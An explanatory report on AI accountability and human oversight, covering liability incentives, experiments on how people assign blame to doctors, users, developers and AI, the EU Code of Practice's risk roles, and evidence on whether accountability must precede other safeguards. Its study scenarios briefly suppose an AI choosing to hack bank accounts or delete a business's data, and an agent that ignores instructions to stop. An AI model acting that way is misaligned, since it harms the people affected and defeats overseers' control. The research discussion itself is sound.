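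The ratings alone can't establish this. Saeri and colleagues say the same mismatch exists in aviation and medicines. Passengers are more vulnerable to a crash than the company that built the plane, and patients are more vulnerable to side effects than the company that made the drug. They argue that mandatory standards, enforcement and liability make up for the mismatch in those industries. We therefore can't infer much about incentives from a mismatch until we know what happens to a company that causes harm.

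Suppose a developer could spend €1 million on a fix that would prevent €5 million of harm to its users. If it had to pay for all the harm, the fix would save it €4 million. If it expected to pay for only a tenth of it, or €500,000, it would save money by leaving the fault in place. The users are equally vulnerable in both cases, so their vulnerability rating wouldn't show the difference in the developer's financial incentive to make the fix.

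Saeri and colleagues say that the developer's vulnerability rating of 3–4 reflects exposure to lawsuits, regulators and damage to its reputation. So by the panel's own judgement, developers already have something to lose. A difference score can also be misleading when an actor's ratings are low. An actor rated 2 on both scales would show no mismatch, yet it would have little reason to act.

So the argument depends on another claim in the paper, that mechanisms like those in aviation are "nascent or absent" for AI, which the Delphi study didn't measure. The law partly supports this claim. The EU has postponed most of its duties for high-risk AI, but companies can already face product liability and discrimination claims. Competition may also discourage caution, as many of the experts commented, and that would be a problem even if users and developers were equally vulnerable.

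Researchers could test the argument directly by studying how companies behave when liability changes. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers only newly launched products, so researchers could compare similar AI products launched shortly before and after its start date. If the newer products got safety fixes sooner, or more testing before release, that would support the argument. The comparison would be weaker if companies had rushed out their riskier products to avoid the new rules, or if the same update fixed both the older and newer products.

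### Wanting an explanation without blaming anyone

Experiments on the public mostly measure blame, but people can expect several other things from whoever caused a harm. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, distinguished eight meanings of responsibility. They showed US residents descriptions of real defendants in Florida, each with a bail recommendation or decision from either a human or an AI program. The human or AI advised a judge in one experiment (200 people) and made the decision itself in the other (194 people). Respondents rated statements such as "The AI program should justify its decision" from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree).

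Respondents agreed most that the adviser or decision-maker, human or AI, should justify itself. They agreed least with statements about blame and compensation. This supports treating an account as separate from blame, since people wanted reasons even where they didn't want to blame anyone.

Respondents in a study by Lima and colleagues gave humans more responsibility than AI for the tasks involved, such as protecting a defendant's rights. The differences were statistically significant, but some were as small as 0.2 points on the seven-point scale. The study found no significant difference between humans and AI in blame, liability or responsibility for causing the outcome, but this doesn't prove that people see the two as equal.

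People held an AI program about as liable as a judge, even though a program can't pay compensation. Respondents rated only the adviser or decision-maker, so they couldn't say that the court or the software company should pay. Lima and colleagues suggest this as one reason the liability ratings were low.

### The radiologist who disagreed with the AI

In a 2025 study, more than 1,300 people judged lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives the results for a case of bleeding in the brain. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the case did not mention AI, and half did when an AI had also missed the bleed. When the AI had found the bleed and the radiologist disagreed with it, nearly three-quarters sided with the patient, almost 20 percentage points more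 than when the case did not mention AI.

Some of this extra blame is fair, since the radiologist had a warning and dismissed it. But unlike the radiologist, the participants knew the warning was correct. AI warnings can be wrong, as most of the sepsis alerts at Michigan were. A jury that hears about one correct alert and none of the false ones will get a poor idea of how reasonable it was to ignore the correct one.

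When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, support for the patient fell from half to a third after participants learned how often the AI's negative results are wrong. A hospital that keeps no record of its AI's error rate may therefore leave its doctors without a useful defence.

A 2026 follow-up tested whether a hospital's workflow affects how mock jurors judge a radiologist who misses a bleed that an AI correctly flagged. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes two versions of the case. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it twice, first without the AI and then with it. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of the mock jurors found the radiologist at fault when the radiologist read the scan once, compared with 53% when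 the radiologist read it twice.

If the nearly 300 mock jurors were split about equally between the two groups, the 95% confidence interval for that 22-point difference runs from about 11 to 33 points. The patient suffered the same brain damage in both versions. Hospital management, not the radiologist, would usually decide whether there is time to read every scan twice, so the radiologist's share of the blame changed with a decision that someone else would usually make.

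### A legal reason to follow the AI

Doctors can also face blame for following AI advice that turns out badly. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this on 2,000 US adults. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and analysed answers from 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians, who were included because German courts rely heavily on medical experts.

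Participants read about a cancer patient harmed by a dose of chemotherapy. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how reasonable the doctor's decision was. These are the average ratings from US adults, grouped by the dose the patient received.

| Dose the patient received | AI had recommended it | AI had advised against it |
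|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

The AI's support raised the rating by 0.42 points for both the standard and the nonstandard dose. Among German adults, the increase was smaller, at 0.30 points for the standard dose and 0.07 for the nonstandard one.

In Tacconelli and colleagues' study, when the AI recommended standard care, US adults rated doctors who accepted the advice 0.71 points higher than doctors who rejected it. The difference was 0.72 points among German physicians and 0.51 among German adults. Dividing these differences by the spread of the ratings gives effect sizes (Cohen's *d*) of about 0.44, 0.47 and 0.32, which are small to medium.

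When the AI recommended nonstandard care, the researchers found accepting and rejecting it "statistically equivalent". But their test allowed a difference of up to half a standard deviation, which is larger than the effects they found for standard care. The observed difference among US adults was only 0.13 points, so the conclusion is reasonable for that group, but it is weaker for the much smaller group of physicians. The researchers also excluded almost half of the US participants for failing attention checks or not finishing the survey, under rules set in advance.

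The experiments on radiologists and chemotherapy both suggest that a doctor who agrees with the AI has some protection if the patient is harmed, while one who overrides it takes a legal risk. This works against human oversight, which depends on doctors being willing to disagree with the AI. An evaluator who finds few overrides at a hospital should therefore ask whether its doctors fear being sued, as well as whether they trust the system too much.

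### Do people blame the nearest human?

The studies of doctors leave this open, because participants judged only the doctor and couldn't blame a developer or hospital instead. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) varied who was closest to the harm. UK and US participants read about money stolen from bank accounts and gave a human and an AI separate blame ratings from 0 to 100. The effect size is the average difference between the two ratings divided by the standard deviation of those differences.

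| What happened | Closest to the harm | Participants | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human told the AI to hack the accounts | AI | 54 | 87 | 47 | 0.96 |
| Human asked for money, AI chose to hack | AI | 56 | 50 | 74 | 0.48 |
| AI told the human to hack the accounts | Human | 78 | 87 | 57 | 0.73 |
| AI asked for money, human chose to hack | Human | 82 | 94 | 25 | 1.80 |

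These ratings depended more on who had chosen to do wrong than on closeness. In the first row, people blamed the human more, although the AI carried out the theft. When both the human and the AI had chosen to do wrong, people blamed the human.

In another experiment, with 159 people, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer, which had either skipped safety tests or ignored their results. People considered the developer an important cause even though it was far removed from the theft. Adding the developer lowered their ratings of the human user, and the drop was significant when the user had innocently asked for money. Their ratings of the AI hardly changed.

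Ratings also depended on how the researchers described the AI. When they presented it as two parts, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out, blame for the innocent user fell from 50 to 28. Participants could have given everyone 100, so they didn't have to blame one actor less in order to blame another more. A company might therefore make its customers look less guilty just by describing its product as a long chain of components.

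These scenarios all involve a deliberate theft. An overseer who misses an error after hours of correct outputs is in a different position, so the experiments don't directly test for a moral crumple zone. They suggest that people are willing to assign blame beyond the nearest human when told what the developer did. If operators still take most of the blame in real cases, one reason may be that investigators and lawyers never bring up the developer's role.

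### When the AI can't take the blame

Jurors who blame an AI have to shift that blame to someone else if a court tells them the AI can't legally be at fault. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 US mock jurors to divide 100% of the fault for an accident between the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. Each juror judged two of four cases, such as one in which an AI deleted a business's data. The researchers then told the jurors that the AI could not legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

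In the first round, 69 of the 190 jurors who passed the checks (36%) gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. Three of them divided the fault the same way in a case about a leaked manuscript: 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. They then reassigned the AI's 15% in different ways.

| Juror | Victim | Deployer | User | What happened to the AI's 15% |
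|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 55% | 35% | The deployer took all of it |
| Second | 12% | 47% | 41% | Everyone's share grew in proportion |
| Third | 25% | 30% | 45% | The victim and the user took more than all of it |

If the victim had lost $100,000 and the law reduced compensation by the victim's share of the fault, the victim would receive $90,000 under the first juror's answer and $75,000 under the third juror's. In the few states where any fault by the victim rules out compensation, the victim would receive nothing under any of the three answers.

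How often blame "leaks" from the AI to the wrong party depends on how one thinks blame should be divided. If the deployer should answer for everything its AI does, as an employer usually does for an employee at work, blame leaked to the victim or the user in 71 of 97 judgements (73%). If everyone's share should instead grow in proportion, it leaked in 26 of 95 (27%). Nguyen, Xu and colleagues report both figures without endorsing either standard.

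Some of these shifts could also occur because people answer inconsistently when asked to divide fault twice. Researchers could estimate the size of this effect by having a comparison group answer the same question twice without learning anything about the AI's legal status.

Users, the people nearest the AI, took some of its blame slightly more often than victims did (48 judgements against 40 by the first standard, with 17 in both groups). A study that offered only operators and companies as choices would have missed the blame placed on victims. Such surveys should list every actor identified in tracing the harm, including the victim, and let respondents add others.

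### Asking inside an organisation

Staff surveys could show whether an organisation knows who would have to explain a harm. But respondents may describe the organisation chart, or name whoever they think ought to be in charge. Asking several people separately about one particular system is one way to avoid this.

Suppose an evaluator asks a board member, a product manager and an engineer at each of 40 companies who would have to explain a harm caused by the company's hiring software. The board member names an executive at 30 companies, but all three people give the same name at only 10. Surveying only board members would give a figure of 75% for companies with someone answerable, although all three people could identify the same person at only 25%. The evaluator should then ask the named person whether they accept the role and whether they could switch the software off.

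A published survey of this kind needs to give the exact question, the respondents' jobs, how many organisations received the survey, and how many replied. For example, if 60% of companies say they hold their technology chief answerable for AI, readers need to know whether the technology chiefs gave that answer themselves.

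## Why accountability and oversight are said to come first

Many frameworks and researchers assume that a company's other safeguards depend on the person who would explain a harm. If so, it matters more whether the company can name that person. On this view, a company has to decide who is answerable and who can stop the system before audits, insurance or incident reports can do much good.

Accountability and oversight are said to come first because other measures against AI harms change nothing until a person acts on them. An audit needs someone obliged to act on its findings, and a liability claim needs a defendant. An incident report needs someone to notice the incident and file the report, and a rule against a harm needs someone able to stop the system. On this view, people act reliably only if they have to answer for doing nothing (accountability) and have the power to intervene (human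 oversight), so both must come before the other measures.

Some of these steps are weak. A €100 spending limit built into a payment agent would block a €6,000 transfer without anybody acting. People also act for reasons other than accountability. An engineer may fix a fault out of professional pride, or because a large customer has threatened to leave. Even if an audit depends on someone with a duty to act, that person doesn't have to be in place before the audit begins. A hospital could appoint them when the first findings arrive.

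### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Calling accountability a prerequisite for a measure can mean that the measure logically requires accountability, that it requires accountability in practice, or only that accountability helps. To tell these apart, an evaluator can try to describe the measure working without accountability.

Liability logically requires a defendant, because a court judgment must be against someone. An audit can lead to repairs that nobody had a duty to make, so at most one could show that audits require such a duty in practice. For example, if organisations fixed 80% of audit findings when someone had a duty to act and 5% when nobody did, the duty would be a practical requirement. If they fixed 60% without it, the duty would only be helpful.

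The logical claim needs only a definition, but the other two need evidence from real organisations. New York's hiring law gives some support to the practical claim in the case of audits, since an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, though the law doesn't show how often employers do that.

### The order in which frameworks list them

NIST, the US standards agency, gives the clearest version of this ordering in its AI Risk Management Framework (2023), which divides AI risk management into four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Govern covers policies, roles and lines of responsibility. NIST expects most users to start with Govern and then move to Map, which identifies the risks of a particular system. But it also describes Govern as running through the other three functions, so that work continues after the initial setup.

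Other frameworks are lists, and the order of a list is poor evidence of priority. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published seven requirements for trustworthy AI, which it considered equally important. *Real-World and Regulatory Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* lists them with human agency and oversight first and accountability last. The OECD's five principles also end with accountability. DCO (2025), an intergovernmental organisation concerned with the digital economy, puts accountability first and human autonomy and oversight last.

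The AI Act seems to treat human oversight as one of the last safeguards. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) quotes Article 14, which directs oversight at risks, in particular where they "persist despite the application of other requirements". Those requirements include risk management, data governance, record keeping, transparency and cybersecurity. Providers still have to design for oversight before selling a system, even though oversight is supposed to address risks that the other safeguards miss.

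### Commitment 8 of the EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which developers can voluntarily use to comply with the AI Act, is more specific about who should do what. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code contains ten commitments for developers of the most advanced models. Its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the underlying obligations. Commitment 8 covers who in the company manages "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models.

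| Responsibility | What it involves | Who can hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces systemic risks | A board committee or another suitable independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives whose work creates the risks, such as the head of research |
| Support and monitoring | Supporting and checking the company's risk management | An executive such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or products |
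| Assurance | Telling the board or independent body whether the arrangements are adequate | A head of internal audit, with outside auditors where appropriate |

The Code presumes that a company has defined its responsibilities clearly enough if it follows this allocation, and it allows simpler arrangements for small companies. The separation between the second and third rows is important because a head of research who wants to release a model soon has a reason to accept a weak risk assessment, so another executive has to check it.

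Commitment 8 also requires that the people responsible get enough staff, money, information and computing power to act, and that the company promote a healthy risk culture. One sign of such a culture is an anonymous survey in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. An evaluator could ask for the survey results as well as the four names.

Although the allocation of responsibility is eighth on the list, the Code treats it as a condition of release. Companies must describe it in a safety framework, which they must approve at least two weeks before placing a model on the market. An earlier deadline also applies, four weeks after they notify the Commission about the model.

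The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) explains how to interpret the commitment. It concentrates on the four responsibilities because they most need clarification. The report examines the commitment's wording, purpose and related law, notes similar practices in other safety-critical industries, and gives companies a checklist. As legal interpretation, it can set out what a company should do first, but it can't show that companies with all four responsibilities in place cause less harm.

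The people in all four roles also work for the company, sit on its board or audit it. A board committee is a forum in Bovens's sense because it can question the head of research, but Commitment 8 gives a harmed person no way to question either of them.

### Meaningful human control

Oversight and accountability can fail separately, since a person may have the power to stop a system without having to explain how they used that power. Meaningful human control, an idea from the debate about autonomous weapons, connects the two. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes its two conditions. *Tracking* means that the system's behaviour responds to a human's reasons. *Tracing* means that others can link the behaviour to a person who understood and could influence it, and so hold that person responsible.

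At Kenwood, the cancelled alert was a good reason to call off the police response, but officers detained the students anyway. If the system includes the procedures around the software, tracking failed. Tracing depends on whether anyone at the school or at Omnilert knew how cancellations reached the police and could have changed the procedure. Even if no individual meets that condition, the school district can still be asked why it ran the detector that way.

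Either condition can hold without the other. A payment agent that halts whenever an accountant objects tracks the accountant's reasons, but tracing fails if nobody understands why it makes the payments it does. If an engineer knowingly releases an agent that ignores instructions to stop, others can trace its behaviour to the engineer, but the agent doesn't track anyone's reasons once it is running.

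This gives the prerequisite argument some support, because a forum can fairly question an overseer who has real control. But meeting the two conditions doesn't create a forum, so a company could control its agents perfectly and still answer to nobody for what it does with them.

The AI Act splits oversight duties between provider and deployer, which makes it harder to trace responsibility for harm. The person who understands an agent may work for one company and the person who can stop it for another. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) discusses this split and argues that oversight which only reacts to problems has limits when applied to agents, and that much oversight has to be built in beforehand.

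### Experts' models of what drives what

A few studies appear to test the ordering directly. Experts rate how strongly each part of AI governance influences the others, and researchers use those ratings to calculate which parts are causes and which are effects.

Shoul, Amini and Arabpour (2025), in *Analysis of the Obstacles to Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 15 experts, 11 of them university staff. The researchers started with two professors and found the others through recommendations. Each expert rated the influence of six obstacles on one another from 0 (none) to 4 (very high). The researchers then used a method called DEMATEL. They averaged the ratings, divided them by the largest row or column total to get a matrix M, and added the indirect influences:

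**T = M + M² + M³ + … = M(I − M)⁻¹**

Here, I is the identity matrix, M² covers influence that passes through one other obstacle, M³ covers influence through two, and so on. An obstacle's net influence is its row total in T (its influence on others) minus its column total (others' influence on it).

| Obstacle | Influence on others | Influence from others | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of transparency | 12.4 | 11.4 | +1.0 |
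| Lack of legal regulation | 12.3 | 11.4 | +0.9 |
| Lack of accountability | 11.6 | 11.5 | +0.1 |
| Privacy violations | 11.5 | 12.0 | −0.5 |
| Bias and discrimination | 10.5 | 11.0 | −0.5 |
| Harm to social justice and livelihoods | 11.0 | 12.0 | −1.0 |

Transparency and law come before accountability on these scores, but the experts' original ratings hardly support that order. They rated the direct influence of poor accountability on transparency at 3.53 and the reverse influence at 3.47, a difference equal to one of the 15 experts changing one answer by one point. Transparency has a much higher net score mainly because the experts thought it had a strong effect on bias.

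Shoul and colleagues then kept only the relationships in T above a threshold of about 2.03. This retained the influence of transparency on accountability (2.08) but removed the reverse (1.95), so the published results show a one-way dependence between two obstacles that the experts thought influenced each other about equally. The researchers acknowledge that the choice of threshold can change the results, and that how they recruited experts may have produced a panel with similar views.

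In *Strategic governance of algorithmic decision systems in organizations*, Patra reached a different order using a literature review, a survey and a version of DEMATEL that allows for imprecise ratings. Risk monitoring by the board and AI governance committees drove the other practices, while transparency and human oversight depended on them. This result supports putting accountability first but places human oversight near the end.

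*Evaluating AI adoption challenges in healthcare using a Multi-Criteria Decision-Making approach* covers 15 obstacles. A lack of AI governance was a cause, with a net influence of +0.65, but data privacy (+0.94) and data quality (+0.87) scored higher. Leadership was slightly more an effect than a cause (−0.12), which doesn't fit well with Patra's result. The study is also about obstacles to adopting AI, which a hospital can do quickly without being accountable for it.

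Other researchers use interpretive structural modelling, which records whether one factor influences another, adds the indirect links and sorts the factors into levels. Akbar, Khan and Liang (2023) used this method with 23 experts in *Ethical Aspects of ChatGPT in Software Engineering Research*, and cited earlier studies that used only five. *Strategic Motivators for Ethical AI System Development* (2025) used the same method and found that staffing and coordination support everything else, while strategy depends on all the other categories.

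These studies used different lists of factors, so their rankings can't be combined. More importantly, they all measure experts' opinions about which factors depend on which. An expert who has learned from NIST that governance comes first will probably rate it as a cause, and the study then reports that belief as a score to two decimal places.

A real test would change the order. Suppose 60 hospitals are about to audit their sepsis alerts. Researchers could randomly choose 30 to appoint a manager with the duty and budget to fix whatever the audit finds, then compare the share of problems each group had fixed after a year. If the other 30 fixed nearly as large a share, a duty to act would be helpful but not necessary.

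BSI (2026), the British standards body, cites data in which 28% of organisations assess the impact of their AI but only 12% have policies on human oversight. If both percentages describe the same organisations, at least 16% assess impact without such a policy. That would rule out only the most literal version of the ordering, in which organisations can't start an assessment until they have an oversight policy. The figures don't show whether anyone acts on the results of these assessments.

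### Why popular safeguards don't settle the order

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of large-scale risk. Only 7.9% of the experts worked in industry. Each range below runs from the risk with the least agreement to the risk with the most.

| Measure | Experts who agreed it would be effective |
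|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Assessing risks before deployment | 70–86% |
| Independent audits before deployment | 62–87% |
| Governance structures, such as a board risk committee and a chief risk officer | 59–79% |

Incident reporting scored higher than governance structures in the survey, which assumed that the law would require every measure, that companies would carry it out well and that competent regulators would oversee it. Those assumptions already include most of what accountability is supposed to provide, so the scores don't show that a company should set up reporting first.

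*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) counted 831 safeguards across 13 documents and put 248 of them (30%) under "Governance & Oversight", a category that appears in every document. This shows that governance and oversight safeguards are popular, but a document can recommend a board committee and an audit without saying whether either depends on the other.

The count also depends heavily on a few sources. A NIST document and a UK government document together supply 373 of the 831 safeguards (45%). The survey by Uuk and colleagues is one of the 13 documents, so the survey and the taxonomy are not independent evidence.

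### Does transparency have to come before accountability?

*Implementing Ethics in AI* (2019) puts transparency first, arguing that establishing accountability requires understanding why the system acted as it did and who made which decisions during development. *Ethics of AI* (2021), a literature review, similarly reports that people must understand a system before they can decide who is liable.

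But much of that understanding comes from accountability, because a forum such as a court can order disclosure. A harmed person needs to know that an AI system was involved and whom to ask, but doesn't need the full explanation before making a complaint.

A court can't obtain records that nobody kept. The European Commission's Code warns that information about an incident may be scattered, lost or overwritten by the time a developer hears of it. So it makes sense to keep records and tell people about the system before anything goes wrong, and to expect a detailed explanation only after a court or other forum has demanded it.

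Human oversight needs more transparency and needs it sooner. *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* suggests that a clinician overseeing an agent may need to know its current state, what it has done, what it will do next and when it should stop. If the clinician gets this information a week later, it can help explain a harm, but it is too late to prevent it.

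### Paying victims without finding a culprit

Compensation doesn't always require fault. Since 1974, a public scheme in New Zealand has covered treatment and part of lost earnings for people injured in accidents. In return, they generally give up the right to sue for compensation. A person injured by an AI system could in principle claim from such a scheme without knowing who built the system.

Someone must still be obliged to pay. Suppose a country sets up a fund for people injured by automated cars. Two manufacturers each have 500,000 cars on the road and pay €20 per car, which gives the fund €20 million. In one year the cars injure 400 people, who receive an average of €50,000 each. The fund can pay everyone without deciding whether any engineer was careless.

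If the first manufacturer's cars caused 300 of the injuries, they cost the fund €15 million, while the other's cost €5 million. Each manufacturer paid €10 million, so the safer one subsidised the more dangerous one. The fund could fix this by charging each company for its own cars' accidents. It would then need to know which company's car was involved in each accident, but it still wouldn't need to know who was to blame.

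This objection is strong against the claim that accountability must come before compensation, but weaker against accountability in general, because a fund that pays promptly may never investigate why the cars keep hitting people. Victims also need a way to appeal if the fund rejects their claim, so the fund itself has to be accountable.

Insurance works similarly only when people insure themselves. A shop that insures its own stock against mistakes by an ordering agent has to prove the loss and show that the policy covers it. Liability insurance, by contrast, pays what the policyholder owes to someone else, so it has nothing to cover if the law can't make the policyholder pay for a harm.

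### Bans and built-in limits

A ban also avoids the question of fault. To enforce a ban on a type of AI system, a regulator has to show that a company used it, but doesn't have to find a victim or identify the engineer responsible. A system that is never switched on needs no human overseer. Enforcement still requires someone who can detect a breach and a company within reach of the law.

Technical safeguards depend least on accountability when they act, but they need maintenance. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Never compromise with vulnerabilities*, report that defences designed for a fixed set of attacks often work less well against new ones. They recommend logs, procedures for escalating incidents and regular patches, all of which somebody has to look after. They also complain that organisations treat governance as an afterthought, which is a good reason to assign the maintenance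 early, but not to delay a safeguard such as a spending limit until a committee has met.

### Oversight that exists only on paper

As Green warned, putting oversight first can do harm if organisations satisfy the requirement just by naming a responsible person and adding a stop button. For example, a benefits office might get permission to automate its decisions because it promised human review, when it would otherwise have had to prove that the algorithm worked.

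Defenders of oversight can fairly reply that this is an argument against fake oversight. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* expects compliance tests to range from simple checklists to experiments on whether oversight works in a particular setting. But if passing a checklist is enough to comply, putting oversight first may leave people worse off than requiring the office to prove the algorithm's accuracy. The evidence Green asked for, that the planned oversight works, should therefore come first.

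Accountability can also discourage incident reporting if people fear that a report will be used against them. The Code addresses this by not treating a report as an admission of wrongdoing. US aviation goes further and lets pilots report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. A reporting system needs people who know that reporting is their job, but it may work better if somebody else investigates fault.

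### What each measure needs

The prerequisite argument is right about some measures and wrong about others.

| Measure | What it needs most | Accountability | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Access to the system, and someone with the duty and budget to act on the findings | Required in practice | Helpful |
| Liability insurance | A policyholder whom the law can make pay | Liability is logically required; an explanation is only helpful | Helpful, since it may prevent claims |
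| No-fault fund, or insurance against one's own losses | Someone bound to pay, and proof of the loss | Required in practice for the fund or insurer, but not for whoever caused the harm | Not required |
| Incident reporting | Someone who notices the incident, and someone who receives the report | A duty to report is required in practice where only the company knows; blame can discourage reports | Helpful for noticing incidents |
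| Ban | A company or person within reach of the law, and an enforcer who can detect breaches | Required in practice | Not required if the system stays off |
| Technical safeguard | Someone to install and maintain it | Helpful | Helpful, and required in practice if the safeguard only raises an alarm |
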